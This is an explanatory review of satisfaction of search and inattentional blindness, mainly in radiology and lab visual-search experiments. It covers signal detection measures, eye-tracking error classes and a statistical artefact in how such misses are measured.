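# Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness: why reviewers who find one error miss the next

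## Two ways of missing an error

In satisfaction of search, someone who has found one abnormality in an image becomes less likely to find another. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on a different task. Radiologists have written about satisfaction of search since the 1960s, and psychologists have since reproduced it in students searching a screen for letters. Both occur in people who are looking carefully, including experts.

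*Dr. Pepe's Diploma Casebook*, a teaching series on the European Society of Radiology's blog, presents the chest X-ray of a 45-year-old woman with chest pain and a mild fever. It shows a rounded opacity, a patch whiter than the tissue around it, in her right lung. The root of that lung is also bigger and denser than the root of the left, and the line beside her windpipe is too thick, both signs of enlarged lymph nodes. The doctors who read the X-ray diagnosed an infection and overlooked the nodes. Three months later the opacity had grown and hollowed out, and a CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the body) showed many enlarged nodes. She had lung cancer that had spread to the middle of her chest.

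Dr. Pepe attributes the oversight to satisfaction of search. That may well be right, but we can't tell from one reading, because the doctors might have missed the nodes even if the lung had been clear. The same is true of another patient in the series, who had a blocked airway, small nodules in the lung and a nodule in the gallbladder. Of the 23 blog readers who sent in an answer, 20 missed the nodules, and 15 diagnosed an allergic condition when the patient had widespread melanoma. Nobody showed the nodules by themselves to another group of readers, so the blocked airway may not be why these readers missed them.

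Satisfaction of search means that readers detect an abnormality less often when another one is present than when it is the only one. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, were the first to test this in a laboratory. They took images that contained a real lesion, added a simulated nodule elsewhere, and scored only what readers reported about the original lesion, which was identical with and without the nodule. Readers judged it less accurately when the nodule was present. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that a faint lesion or a poor image cannot explain these misses, since readers often find the same lesions when nothing else is present. The same can happen when the first find is not a real abnormality, as when a reader fastens on a harmless shadow and then misses a malignant tumour.

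The name "satisfaction of search" comes from an early guess at the cause. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 supposed that a reader looks at an X-ray to learn what it means, and is "satisfied" and stops once an abnormality supplies a meaning. In Hollingworth and colleagues' slightly different reconstruction, the reader's job is to separate abnormal images from normal ones, so finding one abnormality finishes it. Nobody tested either version for almost thirty years, and researchers still dispute whether early stopping is the cause. Cognitive scientists call the effect a "subsequent search miss" because they wanted a label that didn't assume a cause, but the older name is still in use.

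Inattentional blindness can occur without a first find, when attention is on something else. A researcher interviewed by the trade magazine Radiology Today gave the example of someone who is searching for their keys and looks straight at a wallet on the table without noticing it. Similarly, most of the radiologists in one well-known experiment missed a picture of a gorilla in a scan while they were looking for lung nodules. Wu and Wolfe (2019) explain in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that in satisfaction of search, the item already found interferes with noticing others, while in inattentional blindness, the item being looked for does.

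In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Kent, Prajapati and Isles (2025), in *Secondary Spontaneous Pneumothorax in Asthma*, describe a 79-year-old woman with asthma who came to a Scottish hospital short of breath. The admitting team suspected an infection, noted faint shadowing low in the right lung on her chest X-ray, and treated her for an asthma attack. She got worse overnight. The respiratory team then looked at the same X-ray and saw a large right-sided pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Kent and colleagues blame inattentional blindness (the team had infection in mind), satisfaction of search (the shadowing seemed to explain the symptoms) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

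All of these are plausible. Separating satisfaction of search from inattentional blindness would require changing one thing at a time. One test would be to erase the shadowing from the X-ray but keep the suspicion of infection. If the team then saw the pneumothorax, finding the shadowing had caused them to miss it. Another would be to leave the X-ray unchanged and ask the team whether there is air around the lung. If they then saw it, they had missed it because their attention was on the wrong thing. Both explanations could be true of the same X-ray. A hospital can't run either test because it gets only one reading, under one set of expectations.

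### Targets, templates and thresholds

A target is anything the searcher should report, whether or not the searcher had it in mind. This distinction matters in radiology because doctors order an image to answer a particular question, while the reader is responsible for the whole image. Wu and Wolfe give the example of a lung nodule, which is what the reader is looking for in a scan for lung cancer but an incidental finding in a scan for pneumonia. Radiologists are generally expected to report it even when it is incidental.

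What the searcher does have in mind is the search template, a mental picture of what a target looks like. It steers attention. A radiologist looking for lung nodules is drawn to spots that are small, white and round, and this is how an expert can find a nodule quickly in a cluttered image. It also offers one way of relating the two effects. In inattentional blindness the task has set the template before the search begins, and whatever does not fit it gets little attention. In satisfaction of search the first find may retune the template partway through, towards things that resemble it. (That is one of several proposed causes.)

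Counting misses alone is a poor way to measure any of this. For every case and every possible target there are four outcomes:

| | Reader reports a target | Reader reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target is there** | Hit | Miss |
| **Target is not there** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays, 50 with a fracture and 50 without. One week she reports anything faintly suspicious and gets 45 hits and 20 false alarms. The next week, with similar X-rays, she reports only what she feels fairly sure of and gets 30 hits and 5 false alarms. She has raised her reporting threshold, meaning how sure she must be before she reports something, so she misses 15 more fractures but has fewer false alarms. Her detection accuracy, the ability to tell X-rays with a fracture from those without, has stayed the same. If she had dropped to 30 hits and still had 20 false alarms,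 her accuracy would have fallen.

One common measure of accuracy is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each X-ray gives the reader some amount of evidence for a fracture, and measures the gap between the average evidence for broken bones and for sound bones, in units of the spread within each group. It is about 1.5 in both of her weeks, and about 0.5 in the week with 30 hits and 20 false alarms. Radiology researchers more often ask readers how confident they are in each finding, then use those ratings to calculate hits and false alarms at a range of thresholds. The curve through these points, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, describes accuracy separately from any one threshold.

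The distinction has already changed how researchers understand satisfaction of search. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. Half of the X-rays contained another abnormality. The nodule did not detectably change how accurately the radiologists identified those abnormalities, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report them. They spent about as long on each X-ray either way. When the researchers went back to their older experiments, which had used film, they found both the same reluctance and a loss of accuracy.

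The patient's lesion goes unreported in either case, but the two kinds of miss need different remedies. Telling readers to search harder will do little for a reader who has seen the evidence and thinks it too weak to mention, and lowering the threshold for reporting brings more false alarms.

### Never looked at, not recognised, dismissed

A miss can also happen at different points in the reading. Kundel and Nodine, who pioneered eye tracking in radiology, sorted misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time or keeps coming back to it, but dismisses it. Only decision errors depend directly on the reporting threshold, because lowering the threshold can't make a reader report a lesion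 they never noticed.

Researchers need an eye tracker for this because people are poor at reporting where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe one of their own experiments, in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then, on some trials, clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

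Researchers sort misses by gaze time. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the original procedure, in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. Kundel and Nodine classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came to rest within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (roughly three centimetres on a screen at normal viewing distance), a recognition error if it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

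Even search errors can come from expertise, not just carelessness. Experts learn which parts of an image they can skip, and they look at less of it as they improve. Wu and Wolfe compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in one's own kitchen without checking the floor. They cite a study of lung scans in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, yet that portion contained 75% of the nodules. The strategy works well, but it misses anything in the areas experts have learned to skip.

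The scheme's weak point is its cut-off. Kundel and Nodine used 600 milliseconds and other researchers have used 1,000, so a nodule that someone looks at for 800 milliseconds but does not report counts as a decision error under the first cut-off and a recognition error under the second. The choice matters less when gaze times are long. In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists searching chest X-rays for early lung cancer. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and had looked at 65% of them for more than a second. Manning and colleagues concluded that most of the errors were failures of interpretation.

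That conclusion assumes that a long look means the reader recognised something. Brunyé and colleagues object that people also look for a long time at things they cannot make out, so a long gaze can mean that the reader stayed puzzled. Adamo and colleagues add that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so no single cut-off can be right for all of them. Whether a reader "looked at" an abnormality also depends partly on how looking is defined. The distance from the centre of gaze at which a person can pick out a target depends on the target's size and surroundings. In one experiment with brief glimpses of chest X-rays, detection had fallen by half at 5 degrees from the centre of gaze.

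Researchers can also classify misses by what readers say they are attending to. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 20 observers described this aloud while reading chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Adamo and colleagues report that fewer of the misses counted as decision errors with this method than when researchers sorted them by gaze time. But satisfaction of search itself also shrank while the observers were talking, perhaps because talking made them more deliberate. The percentages for each kind of miss are therefore rough, though it seems safe to say that readers look at many of the abnormalities they fail to report.

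Like the radiologist, people who check long documents do not know how many errors there are, so they cannot tell when they have found the last one. They can skip a page, read a wrong figure without registering it, or notice it and let it pass. AI systems now write reports, spreadsheets and code for experts to judge, so it matters whether catching one mistake makes a reviewer more likely to miss the next.

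## What radiologists miss after finding a first abnormality

Only an experiment can show radiologists the same X-ray with and without the first abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues developed a way to do this in 1990, and most later radiology experiments on satisfaction of search follow their method.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Berbaum and colleagues compared readings of the same images with and without an added lung nodule, which never overlapped the real, or "native", lesion. They counted only what readers reported about the native lesion. They added nodules because, according to Adamo and colleagues, researchers could simulate few other abnormalities realistically on a chest X-ray. A test like this also needs images without a native lesion, because researchers must count false alarms to separate readers' accuracy in detecting lesions from their threshold for reporting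 them.

The researchers compared the area under each reader's ROC curve with and without the nodule. The area is the chance that a reader will be more suspicious of a randomly chosen image with a native lesion than of one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The average area was smaller with the nodule (p = 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 40 experiments if the nodule had no effect). An index closely related to d′ also fell (p = 0.017). The result was weaker when the researchers pooled the readers' answers into a single curve, with p = 0.080 for the area and 0.047 for the index. People use confidence scales differently, so pooling may blur a real difference, but one experiment with p-values like these provides only limited evidence.

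In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) then tested ten observers and combined the results with those of an earlier experiment. Adding the nodule again lowered accuracy. They also interrupted the search to time it, and the interruptions lowered accuracy too, so recording a search in detail may change it.

Berbaum and colleagues' 2015 reanalysis of the film experiments from 1990 and 2000 gives the size of the loss, which p-values don't measure. When reports at every level of confidence are counted, readers found about 60% of the native lesions without the nodule and 52% with it. They therefore missed about eight more of every 100 native lesions when the nodule was present.

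The figure of eight in 100 may understate the effect of having just found an abnormality. As Adamo and colleagues point out, the method ignores the order in which readers find things. The average therefore includes cases where the reader never noticed the nodule or reported the native lesion first. It is hard to see how finding the nodule could have interfered then.

### Lower accuracy or a higher threshold

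Suppose a reader sees 100 X-rays that show a native abnormality and 100 that do not, with a d′ of 1.5. She reports 77 of the abnormalities and raises 23 false alarms. After the researchers add a nodule to every X-ray, she reports only 67 of the abnormalities. There are two quite different ways in which this could have happened:

| | Abnormalities reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
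| **Without the nodule** | 77 | 23 | 1.5 |
| **With the nodule, Type I** | 67 | 23 | 1.2 |
| **With the nodule, Type II** | 67 | 15 | 1.5 |

In a Type I error her accuracy has fallen. In a Type II error her reporting threshold has risen, so she loses ten abnormalities but also avoids eight false alarms. (Statisticians use the same two names for something unrelated.)

Berbaum and colleagues' 2015 experiment on chest X-rays is the clearest example of Type II. The native abnormalities ranged from rib fractures and a collapsed part of a lung to gallstones, and many were hard to spot. At the point on each curve where readers would raise false alarms on 10% of the normal X-rays, they detected 32.9% of the abnormalities without the nodule and 32.6% with it (P = .93).

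The radiologists were less ready to report other abnormalities when the nodule was present (P < .001). Counting every report, they identified 47% of the native abnormalities without the nodule and 40% with it. On X-rays with no native abnormality, their false reports of something other than a nodule fell from 17% without the nodule to 12% with it. Reading time did not detectably change (P = .58).

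The older film experiments contain some of both Type I and Type II errors. In the reports that readers were surest of, the nodule cut detection from 44% to 39% while false alarms stayed at around 5%, as in a Type I error. Across all reports, false alarms also fell, from 33% to 25%, a change of threshold that nobody had noticed until the 2015 reanalysis. Adamo and colleagues class the film results as mainly Type I and the results from digital X-rays as mainly Type II.

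Berbaum and colleagues do not know why the effect changed, though they suspect changes in how radiologists train and work. Between the two sets of experiments, screens replaced film and doctors began ordering many more CT and MR scans. The X-rays and the readers were also different, so the change may have had nothing to do with the technology. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues used the same design with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. Adamo and colleagues also count that experiment as Type II.

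A radiologist who stops mentioning doubtful shadows after finding a nodule makes a Type II error. This spares some patients an unnecessary scan but leaves others with an unreported fracture, so whether it does harm on balance depends on how much harm the false alarms would have done. A Type I error has no such benefit because it doesn't prevent false alarms.

### Broken bones

*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes a 2000 study in which Ashman, Yu and Wolfman tested readers on bone X-rays with several findings. The readers detected the first finding about 78% of the time, but second and third findings only about 40% of the time.

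Most of the gap between 78% and 40% could exist without any satisfaction of search. If a film shows one obvious fracture and two faint ones, readers will tend to report the obvious one first and miss the faint ones, even if finding the first doesn't affect their search for the others. Ashman and colleagues did not compare the same images with and without the first abnormality, so their study can't separate the effect of finding it from the difficulty of finding the others.

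In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) created 65 simulated accident victims by combining X-rays from different real patients that looked as if they belonged to one person. In 46 of these simulated patients, one X-ray showed a subtle fracture. Readers saw each patient twice, once with no fractures on the other X-rays and once with one of those X-rays replaced by one showing an additional fracture. They detected the subtle fracture less accurately when they had reported the additional one. The two fractures were on separate films, so visual clutter around the subtle fracture cannot have caused this.

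In *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (2007) tested whether a worse injury is more distracting. They used 70 simulated patients, each with images of three parts of the body. An added fracture, when there was one, appeared in the first part, and the subtle test fractures appeared in the second or third. One patient had a barely visible break in a small bone of the foot and a normal chest X-ray. In one experiment this patient also had a broken hip socket, which was fairly easy to see but not life-threatening. In another, the hip was sound and a CT scan showed a dislocation of the neck, with one vertebra pushed forward over the next.

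The lesser fractures made 12 radiology readers substantially worse at detecting the test fractures (P < .01). The severe fractures had no such effect on 12 other radiology readers or on 17 orthopaedic readers, who deal with such injuries more directly. In an earlier, smaller experiment, by contrast, readers missed more test fractures beside major injuries than beside minor ones, according to *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*. But that experiment had only ten cases, and only one lacked a test fracture, so the researchers could not estimate false alarms with any precision.

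The 2007 result had another possible explanation. Most of the severe injuries were on CT scans and the test fractures were on ordinary X-rays, and perhaps finding an abnormality on one kind of image does not interfere with searching another. In *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures may not be induced* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues again used 70 simulated patients, but showed the severe injuries on X-rays too. Severe injuries still did not lower the 24 readers' accuracy on the subtle fractures.

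Twelve readers were enough to reveal the effect of minor fractures, while 53 readers across three experiments with a very similar design showed no effect from major ones. These experiments could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have detected one as large as that from minor fractures. The researchers concluded that satisfaction of search does not arise mainly from injuries that need major intervention. It is less clear why severe injuries would not cause it. Radiologists who see a broken neck may expect other injuries and look for them, but these experiments did not test that.

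### Virtual mammograms and hidden faces

Satisfaction of search can occur in breast cancer screening and diagnosis because a patient can have more than one tumour. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed a dense mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A CT scan to see how far the cancer had spread then showed a mass in the left breast, which was also cancer. When radiologists went back to the original mammogram, they saw a faint asymmetry in the left breast that nobody had reported.

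Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, ran the first experiment on satisfaction of search in breast images. They used software to generate artificial breasts and inserted lesions, which were either masses (lumps of dense tissue) or calcifications (specks of calcium). They made 15 images with two lesions, two copies of each with one lesion or the other removed, and seven images with no lesions, for a total of 52. The participants were 34 people with experience of breast images, about half of them still in training, and 42 university students who had never read a medical image. They all knew that an image could contain up to two lesions, and they clicked on anything they thought was a lesion.

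The researchers measured how often participants who had found one lesion in an image also found the other, and compared this with how often participants found that other lesion in a copy of the image where it appeared alone. The detection rate fell from 52.2% when a lesion appeared alone to 29.6% when it was the second lesion. The drop was just as large for the experienced group as for the students.

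The two groups did differ in which lesions they missed. Students found the second lesion 18.9% of the time when it was a different kind from the first, and 36.7% of the time when it was the same kind. Experienced participants found it about equally often in both cases (29.8% and 29.4%). Adamo and colleagues suggest that experienced readers know masses and calcifications often occur together, and so switch more quickly between looking for one and looking for the other.

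The drop of 22.6 percentage points is not a reliable estimate for breast clinics. The experienced participants were no better overall than students, which suggests that their knowledge was of little use in the task. Each image was a single slice through an artificial breast, all the masses were identical, and participants could not zoom in or change the contrast. Only seven participants worked mainly as breast imagers. Both groups also clicked on healthy tissue in more than half of the images that had one lesion.

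The researchers did not calculate ROC curves, so the drop could be of either type. Participants made fewer false clicks when there were two lesions, which might mean they had become more reluctant to click. But they had also been told to expect at most two lesions, so anyone who had already clicked twice had a reason to stop.

In a more recent experiment outside medicine, Hollingworth and colleagues hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Some faces were easy to see and others blended into the leaves. Each of the 36 test scenes came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both. Each participant saw only one version of a scene, which avoids a weakness of designs where people see the same image more than once and may remember it. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene, to imitate the time pressure on radiologists.

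Sixty people from the general public searched forest scenes for faces. They found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the scene also contained an obvious face. They found about 95% of the obvious faces in either case. Hollingworth and colleagues also tested 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna, who found 68.5% of the faint faces alone (74 of 108) and 50.0% beside an obvious one (54 of 108). Each radiologist saw only six scenes of each sort. The researchers had calculated that a reliable test needed 40 participants, and they treat the radiologists' results as a supplement to the larger experiment. But the radiologists were clearly not immune to the effect, and nothing about disease could have misled them, because the scenes were not medical images.

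The losses in these newer experiments (10 to 23 percentage points) are larger than the seven or eight points in chest X-rays, probably in part because of the scoring. The mammogram experiment counted only lesions that came second, and participants viewing the forest scenes nearly always found the obvious face first, whereas the chest experiments average over all cases, including those in which the reader never saw the nodule. The artificial tasks may also exaggerate the effect, since the researchers designed them to bring it out.

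### When the verdict is already settled

Cancer drug trials offer evidence from qualified radiologists doing real work. In many trials, radiologists who are not treating the patients review all the scans centrally using RECIST, a standard set of rules for deciding whether a cancer has shrunk, stayed stable or progressed. Progression is often the outcome the trial measures. The radiologists compare each patient's scans over time, and part of their job is to mark new lesions.

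Sharma, Kota and colleagues (2022), in *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging*, examined imaging reviews from four trials, covering 1,655 patients and 8,036 rounds of assessment. They focused on patients whose cancer had progressed and found that reviewers who had established progression left a statistically significant proportion of additional new lesions unmarked. They attribute this to satisfaction of search rather than incompetence.

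The reviewers may equally have seen some of these lesions and left them out. Under RECIST, one unmistakable new lesion establishes progression, so marking a second does not change the result. Reviewers who know this have less reason to look for a second lesion or record it. Because the scans were real, Sharma and colleagues could not remove the evidence of progression to test whether reviewers would then have marked the other lesions.

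Even with that doubt, the trial reviews are closer than the laboratory experiments to a situation common outside medicine. An examiner who has found one fatal mistake in a piece of work may already know that it fails. The remaining mistakes won't change that verdict, but they matter if somebody later uses the list of mistakes to correct the work.

### How common it is in hospitals

Estimates of how often satisfaction of search affects patients vary widely. ESR's *Dr Pepe's Diploma Casebook Case 105* attributes about 22% of all errors to it and reports that readers find additional abnormalities less than half of the time. Adamo and colleagues say it accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors, citing a 1997 study by Anbari and West of missed diagnoses on X-rays of injured necks. The 22% and the one-third are shares of errors, so neither gives the chance that a patient's second abnormality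 will go unreported.

Researchers usually get such figures by collecting incomplete readings and working out afterwards what went wrong. Taylor describes a large collection of this sort at a children's hospital in Boston. Since 2003 his department had reviewed more than 477,000 cases, comparing the original reports with a later look at the images and with what happened to the patients. They found 11,346 discrepancies, or 2.4% of the cases. In one case, a seven-year-old boy had hurt his elbow in a fall. The radiologist reported two subtle fractures but missed that the head of one of the forearm bones was out of joint.

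In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed the records of patients whose diagnosis had been delayed. According to *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, an AuntMinnie trade news report on an earlier presentation of the work, they had gathered 656 such examinations between July 2002 and January 2010. In 196 of these cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination. Kim and Mansfield attributed the errors to several causes, including satisfaction of search, faulty reasoning and "under-reading", which means missing something visible.

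The weak step is assigning a cause to each miss, because the old report shows that the radiologist found something else but not whether finding it led to the miss. Suppose that radiologists overlook 30% of rib fractures on chest X-rays, whatever else is on the film. Among 100 patients who have pneumonia and a rib fracture, they will miss about 30 of the fractures. A reviewer who finds pneumonia in all 30 reports could attribute every miss to satisfaction of search, though the pneumonia had no effect. In an experiment, radiologists would also miss about 30 of the fractures on versions of the same X-rays without pneumonia.

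The collections are also incomplete, and the gaps are hard to fill. They include a miss only if somebody later notices it, so an abnormality that never caused trouble is likely to be left out. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) distinguishes a discrepancy, in which two interpretations differ, from an error, in which one is wrong by some appropriate standard. When two readings differ, the second reader may be the one who is wrong. A reviewer who already knows the final diagnosis will also find the abnormality easier to see than the original radiologist did.

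Finally, the share of errors due to satisfaction of search depends on how many patients have a second abnormality to miss. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives a range of 6% to 60% for the proportion of breast malignancies that occur in more than one place. At 60%, ten times as many patients would be exposed to satisfaction of search as at 6%, even if radiologists were equally susceptible to it.

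## Telling a real effect from a statistical artefact

Radiologists' time is scarce, so most experiments on them have had at most a few dozen readers and fewer than a hundred images. Psychologists can recruit students more easily and show each one hundreds of simple displays. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, were the first to demonstrate the effect outside radiology, in ten experiments with untrained searchers.

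The searchers looked for T shapes among L shapes on a screen. Each shape was two bars at right angles, and one bar met the other exactly at its middle in a T and slightly to one side in an L. Some Ts were dark grey and stood out, while others were light grey, like most of the Ls. A display could contain one or two Ts in random places, and the searchers clicked on each one they found. They missed a light T more often when they had found a dark one in the same display than when the light T was the only target.

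Searchers also did worse on displays with two faint Ts, so the effect doesn't require one target to be easier to see than the other. Its size depended on how common each type of target was, how many targets the searchers expected, and whether they were working for a reward or under time pressure. Fleck and colleagues suggest that an airport screener who spots a water bottle may then be more likely to miss a box cutter.

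The psychologists recorded clicks without asking how confident the searchers were, so they could not draw ROC curves as radiology researchers do. Instead, they compared hit rates, the share of faint Ts that people found. A hit rate mixes accuracy with the reporting threshold. It also depends on which displays are counted, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

### How dropping cases creates a false loss

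Fleck and colleagues counted every two-target display in which the searcher found the dark T, whether before or after the faint one. Later researchers kept only the displays in which the searcher found the dark T first, since finding it second would be too late to interfere with finding the faint one. They compared the hit rate for the faint T in those displays with its hit rate when it appeared alone. Biggs (2017), in *Getting satisfied with "satisfaction of search"*, calls this the baseline method, which became standard in psychology.

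The baseline method can show a loss where there is none, even though it looks stricter. Suppose a searcher sees 100 displays, each with an obvious target and a subtle one. She always finds the obvious target. She finds the subtle one in 60 displays, as often as she would if it were alone, so finding one target has no effect on finding the other. In 15 of those 60, she happens to find the subtle target first.

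| What the searcher finds | Displays | Baseline method |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious target, then subtle target** | 45 | Counted as a hit |
| **Obvious target only** | 40 | Counted as a miss |
| **Subtle target, then obvious target** | 15 | Dropped |

She found the subtle target in 45 of the remaining 85 displays, or 53%. She finds it 60% of the time when it is alone, so her accuracy seems to drop by seven percentage points after she finds the obvious target, though nothing has impaired her search. The drop appears because the method excludes 15 successes and no failures, since a target she never found can't have been the one she found first.

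The false loss grows as the order in which she finds the targets becomes less predictable. If she had found the subtle target first in 30 of the 60 displays, her rate of finding it after the obvious one would be 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the apparent loss would be 17 points. If she had always found the obvious target first, there would be no false loss.

### Matched cases

Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019) explained in *How to correctly put the "subsequent" in subsequent search miss errors* that people tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining targets are harder than average. Comparing them with all single targets, easy and hard, is therefore unfair.

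They corrected for this by borrowing the radiologists' method of matched cases. They made displays in sets of three: one with a dark T and a faint T, one with an L in place of the dark T, and one with an L in place of the faint T. If a searcher found the dark T first in the two-target display, the researchers compared the hit rate for the faint T there with its hit rate in the copy where it was the only T. If the searcher found the faint T first, they left that set out of both sides of the comparison.

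Sixty students searched 297 displays each, with up to 15 seconds per display. For half of the students, each pair of targets was a dark T and a faint one, while the other half saw only black items. The first group found the faint T first in about 28% of the two-target displays, so the baseline method would discard more than a quarter of their data.

The targets that students found first were indeed easier, since students also found them more often and faster in the copies where those targets appeared alone. Matching the displays reduced the loss only slightly, from 19.0 to 16.9 percentage points for the faint Ts and from 24.4 to 22.0 for the black Ts. With matched displays, 58 of the 60 students still did worse on second targets.

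Matching works only to the extent that the display itself determines how hard a target is to find. In the invented example, suppose the 15 subtle targets the searcher found first are in displays where anyone would find them. She would also find them when they were alone, so leaving those displays out of both conditions gives 45 out of 85 in each, and the false loss disappears. But if she found them first because her eyes happened to land there, the other 85 displays are no harder than the 15. She would find about 51 of their subtle targets when they were alone, which is still 60%, so matching would not reduce the false loss.

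*A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) used the 2019 data to test how much the display determines which target is easier to find. In about 28% of the sets, the student found the faint T first when both targets were present. In about 29%, the student found the faint T faster than the dark one when each was alone. If the display decided everything, these would be the same sets, and if it decided nothing, both results would occur together by chance in about 8% of all sets. They occurred together in 12%. Much of what makes a target easy to find on one occasion is therefore luck, alertness or what the searcher has just been looking at, which a copy of the display can't reproduce.

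### The expected rate

Instead of trying to make the two sides comparable, Becker and colleagues calculate what the hit rate after a first find would be if finding one target made no difference to finding the other. They then test whether the real rate is lower. Their calculation uses three quantities:

- *a* is the chance of finding the subtle target when it is alone.
- *b* is the chance of finding the obvious target when it is alone.
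- *s* is the share of displays, among those where the searcher found both targets, in which she found the subtle one second.

The expected rate is then:

expected rate = (*a* × *b* × *s*) ÷ (*a* × *b* × *s* + *b* × (1 − *a*))

The top line is the chance of finding the obvious target and then the subtle one. The bottom line adds the chance of finding only the obvious target. In the example, *a* is 0.60, *b* is 1 and *s* is 45 out of 60, or 0.75. The formula gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. This matches the searcher's score, so the formula correctly shows no impairment.

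Now suppose finding the obvious target does harm her search, and she goes on to find the subtle one in only 30 displays instead of 45. Her rate after a first find is 30 out of 85, or 35%. The baseline method gives a loss of 25 points because it compares this with 60%, but the loss from the expected rate of 53% is 18 points.

Since *b* appears in every term, it cancels out. This is useful in radiology, where researchers have often added a nodule to an X-ray without ever showing the nodule on its own. *s* can be estimated from the order in which people click. Becker and colleagues also estimate it from single-target displays alone, by pairing each of a person's search times for the subtle target with each of their search times for the obvious one and counting how often the subtle target took longer. The two estimates were similar.

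The value of *a* has to come from displays where the subtle target is the only target. A 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues restates the formula with *a* and *b* taken from two-target displays, which can hide a real effect. In the impaired example, the searcher found the subtle target in 45 of the 100 two-target displays (15 times first and 30 times second). Using 0.45 for *a* and 30 out of 45 for *s* gives an expected rate of 35%, the same as her actual rate, so she would seem unimpaired. This would happen for any searcher who always finds the obvious target, however large the loss.

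Becker and colleagues first tried their formula on two of their own experiments, in which 59 students searched for Ts and Os among Qs and Ls. With the baseline method, both experiments showed a statistically significant loss for both letters. With the formula, the loss disappeared. The students' scores after a first find were what one would expect if the finds were independent, and a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over an effect by between 4.5 and 7 to 1. The students also found each letter about as often in displays with both as in displays with one, which suggests that the loss was an artefact of the baseline method.

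### One data set, four answers

The 2019 experiment with dark and faint Ts is a better test because researchers have analysed data from the same 30 students in several ways. We can compare these analyses using Cohen's d, which here is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the loss across students. With the baseline method, the average loss was 19.0 points and the standard deviation was 11.6, so d is 1.63.

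| Method | Displays counted for the faint T | Compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fleck and colleagues** | Dark T found, before or after | All faint Ts that appeared alone | 0.93 |
| **Baseline method** | Dark T found first | All faint Ts that appeared alone | 1.63 |
| **Matched cases** | Dark T found first | The same faint Ts, alone | 1.50 |
| **Becker and colleagues** | Dark T found first | Expected rate | 0.95 |

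The loss was statistically significant in all four analyses, and it remained so (d = 0.79) when the researchers kept every two-target display. The effect was therefore real in these students, as it was in a 2026 experiment at the University of Iowa that also corrected for the artefact. But the baseline method made the loss look almost twice as large as the formula did.

The 2010 method does not create a false loss when the finds are independent. In the invented example, it correctly gives 60 out of 100. But it includes displays where the searcher found the faint target first, which dilutes any real loss. The baseline method removed that dilution but introduced the artefact.

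Becker and colleagues could not say which published results would disappear under their formula, because most papers report neither the order in which people found the targets nor the full response times. The results most likely to disappear are small losses in experiments where people often found the targets in either order. The loss of 22.6 points in virtual mammograms came from a comparison with matched images, so some of it may also be an artefact.

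The artefact can distort comparisons between groups. Adamo and colleagues argued in 2019 that it should inflate the effect about equally in every condition, so a finding of more misses in one condition than another would usually stand. Becker and colleagues reply that this holds only if both groups find single targets equally often and find the two targets in the same order equally often. Experts and novices may well differ in both respects. In 2021, *Great expectations* described two groups of searchers, given slightly different instructions, who found both targets in about the same share of two-target displays (56% and 53%) but differed significantly on measures of satisfaction of search. Those measures use each group's success at finding single targets as a baseline, so a group can appear more prone to the effect simply because it is better at finding single targets.

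How large a loss seems depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of hits. Biggs gives the example of a ten-point loss, which is small for a target that people find 95% of the time but large for one they find 35% of the time, where it removes more than a quarter of the hits.

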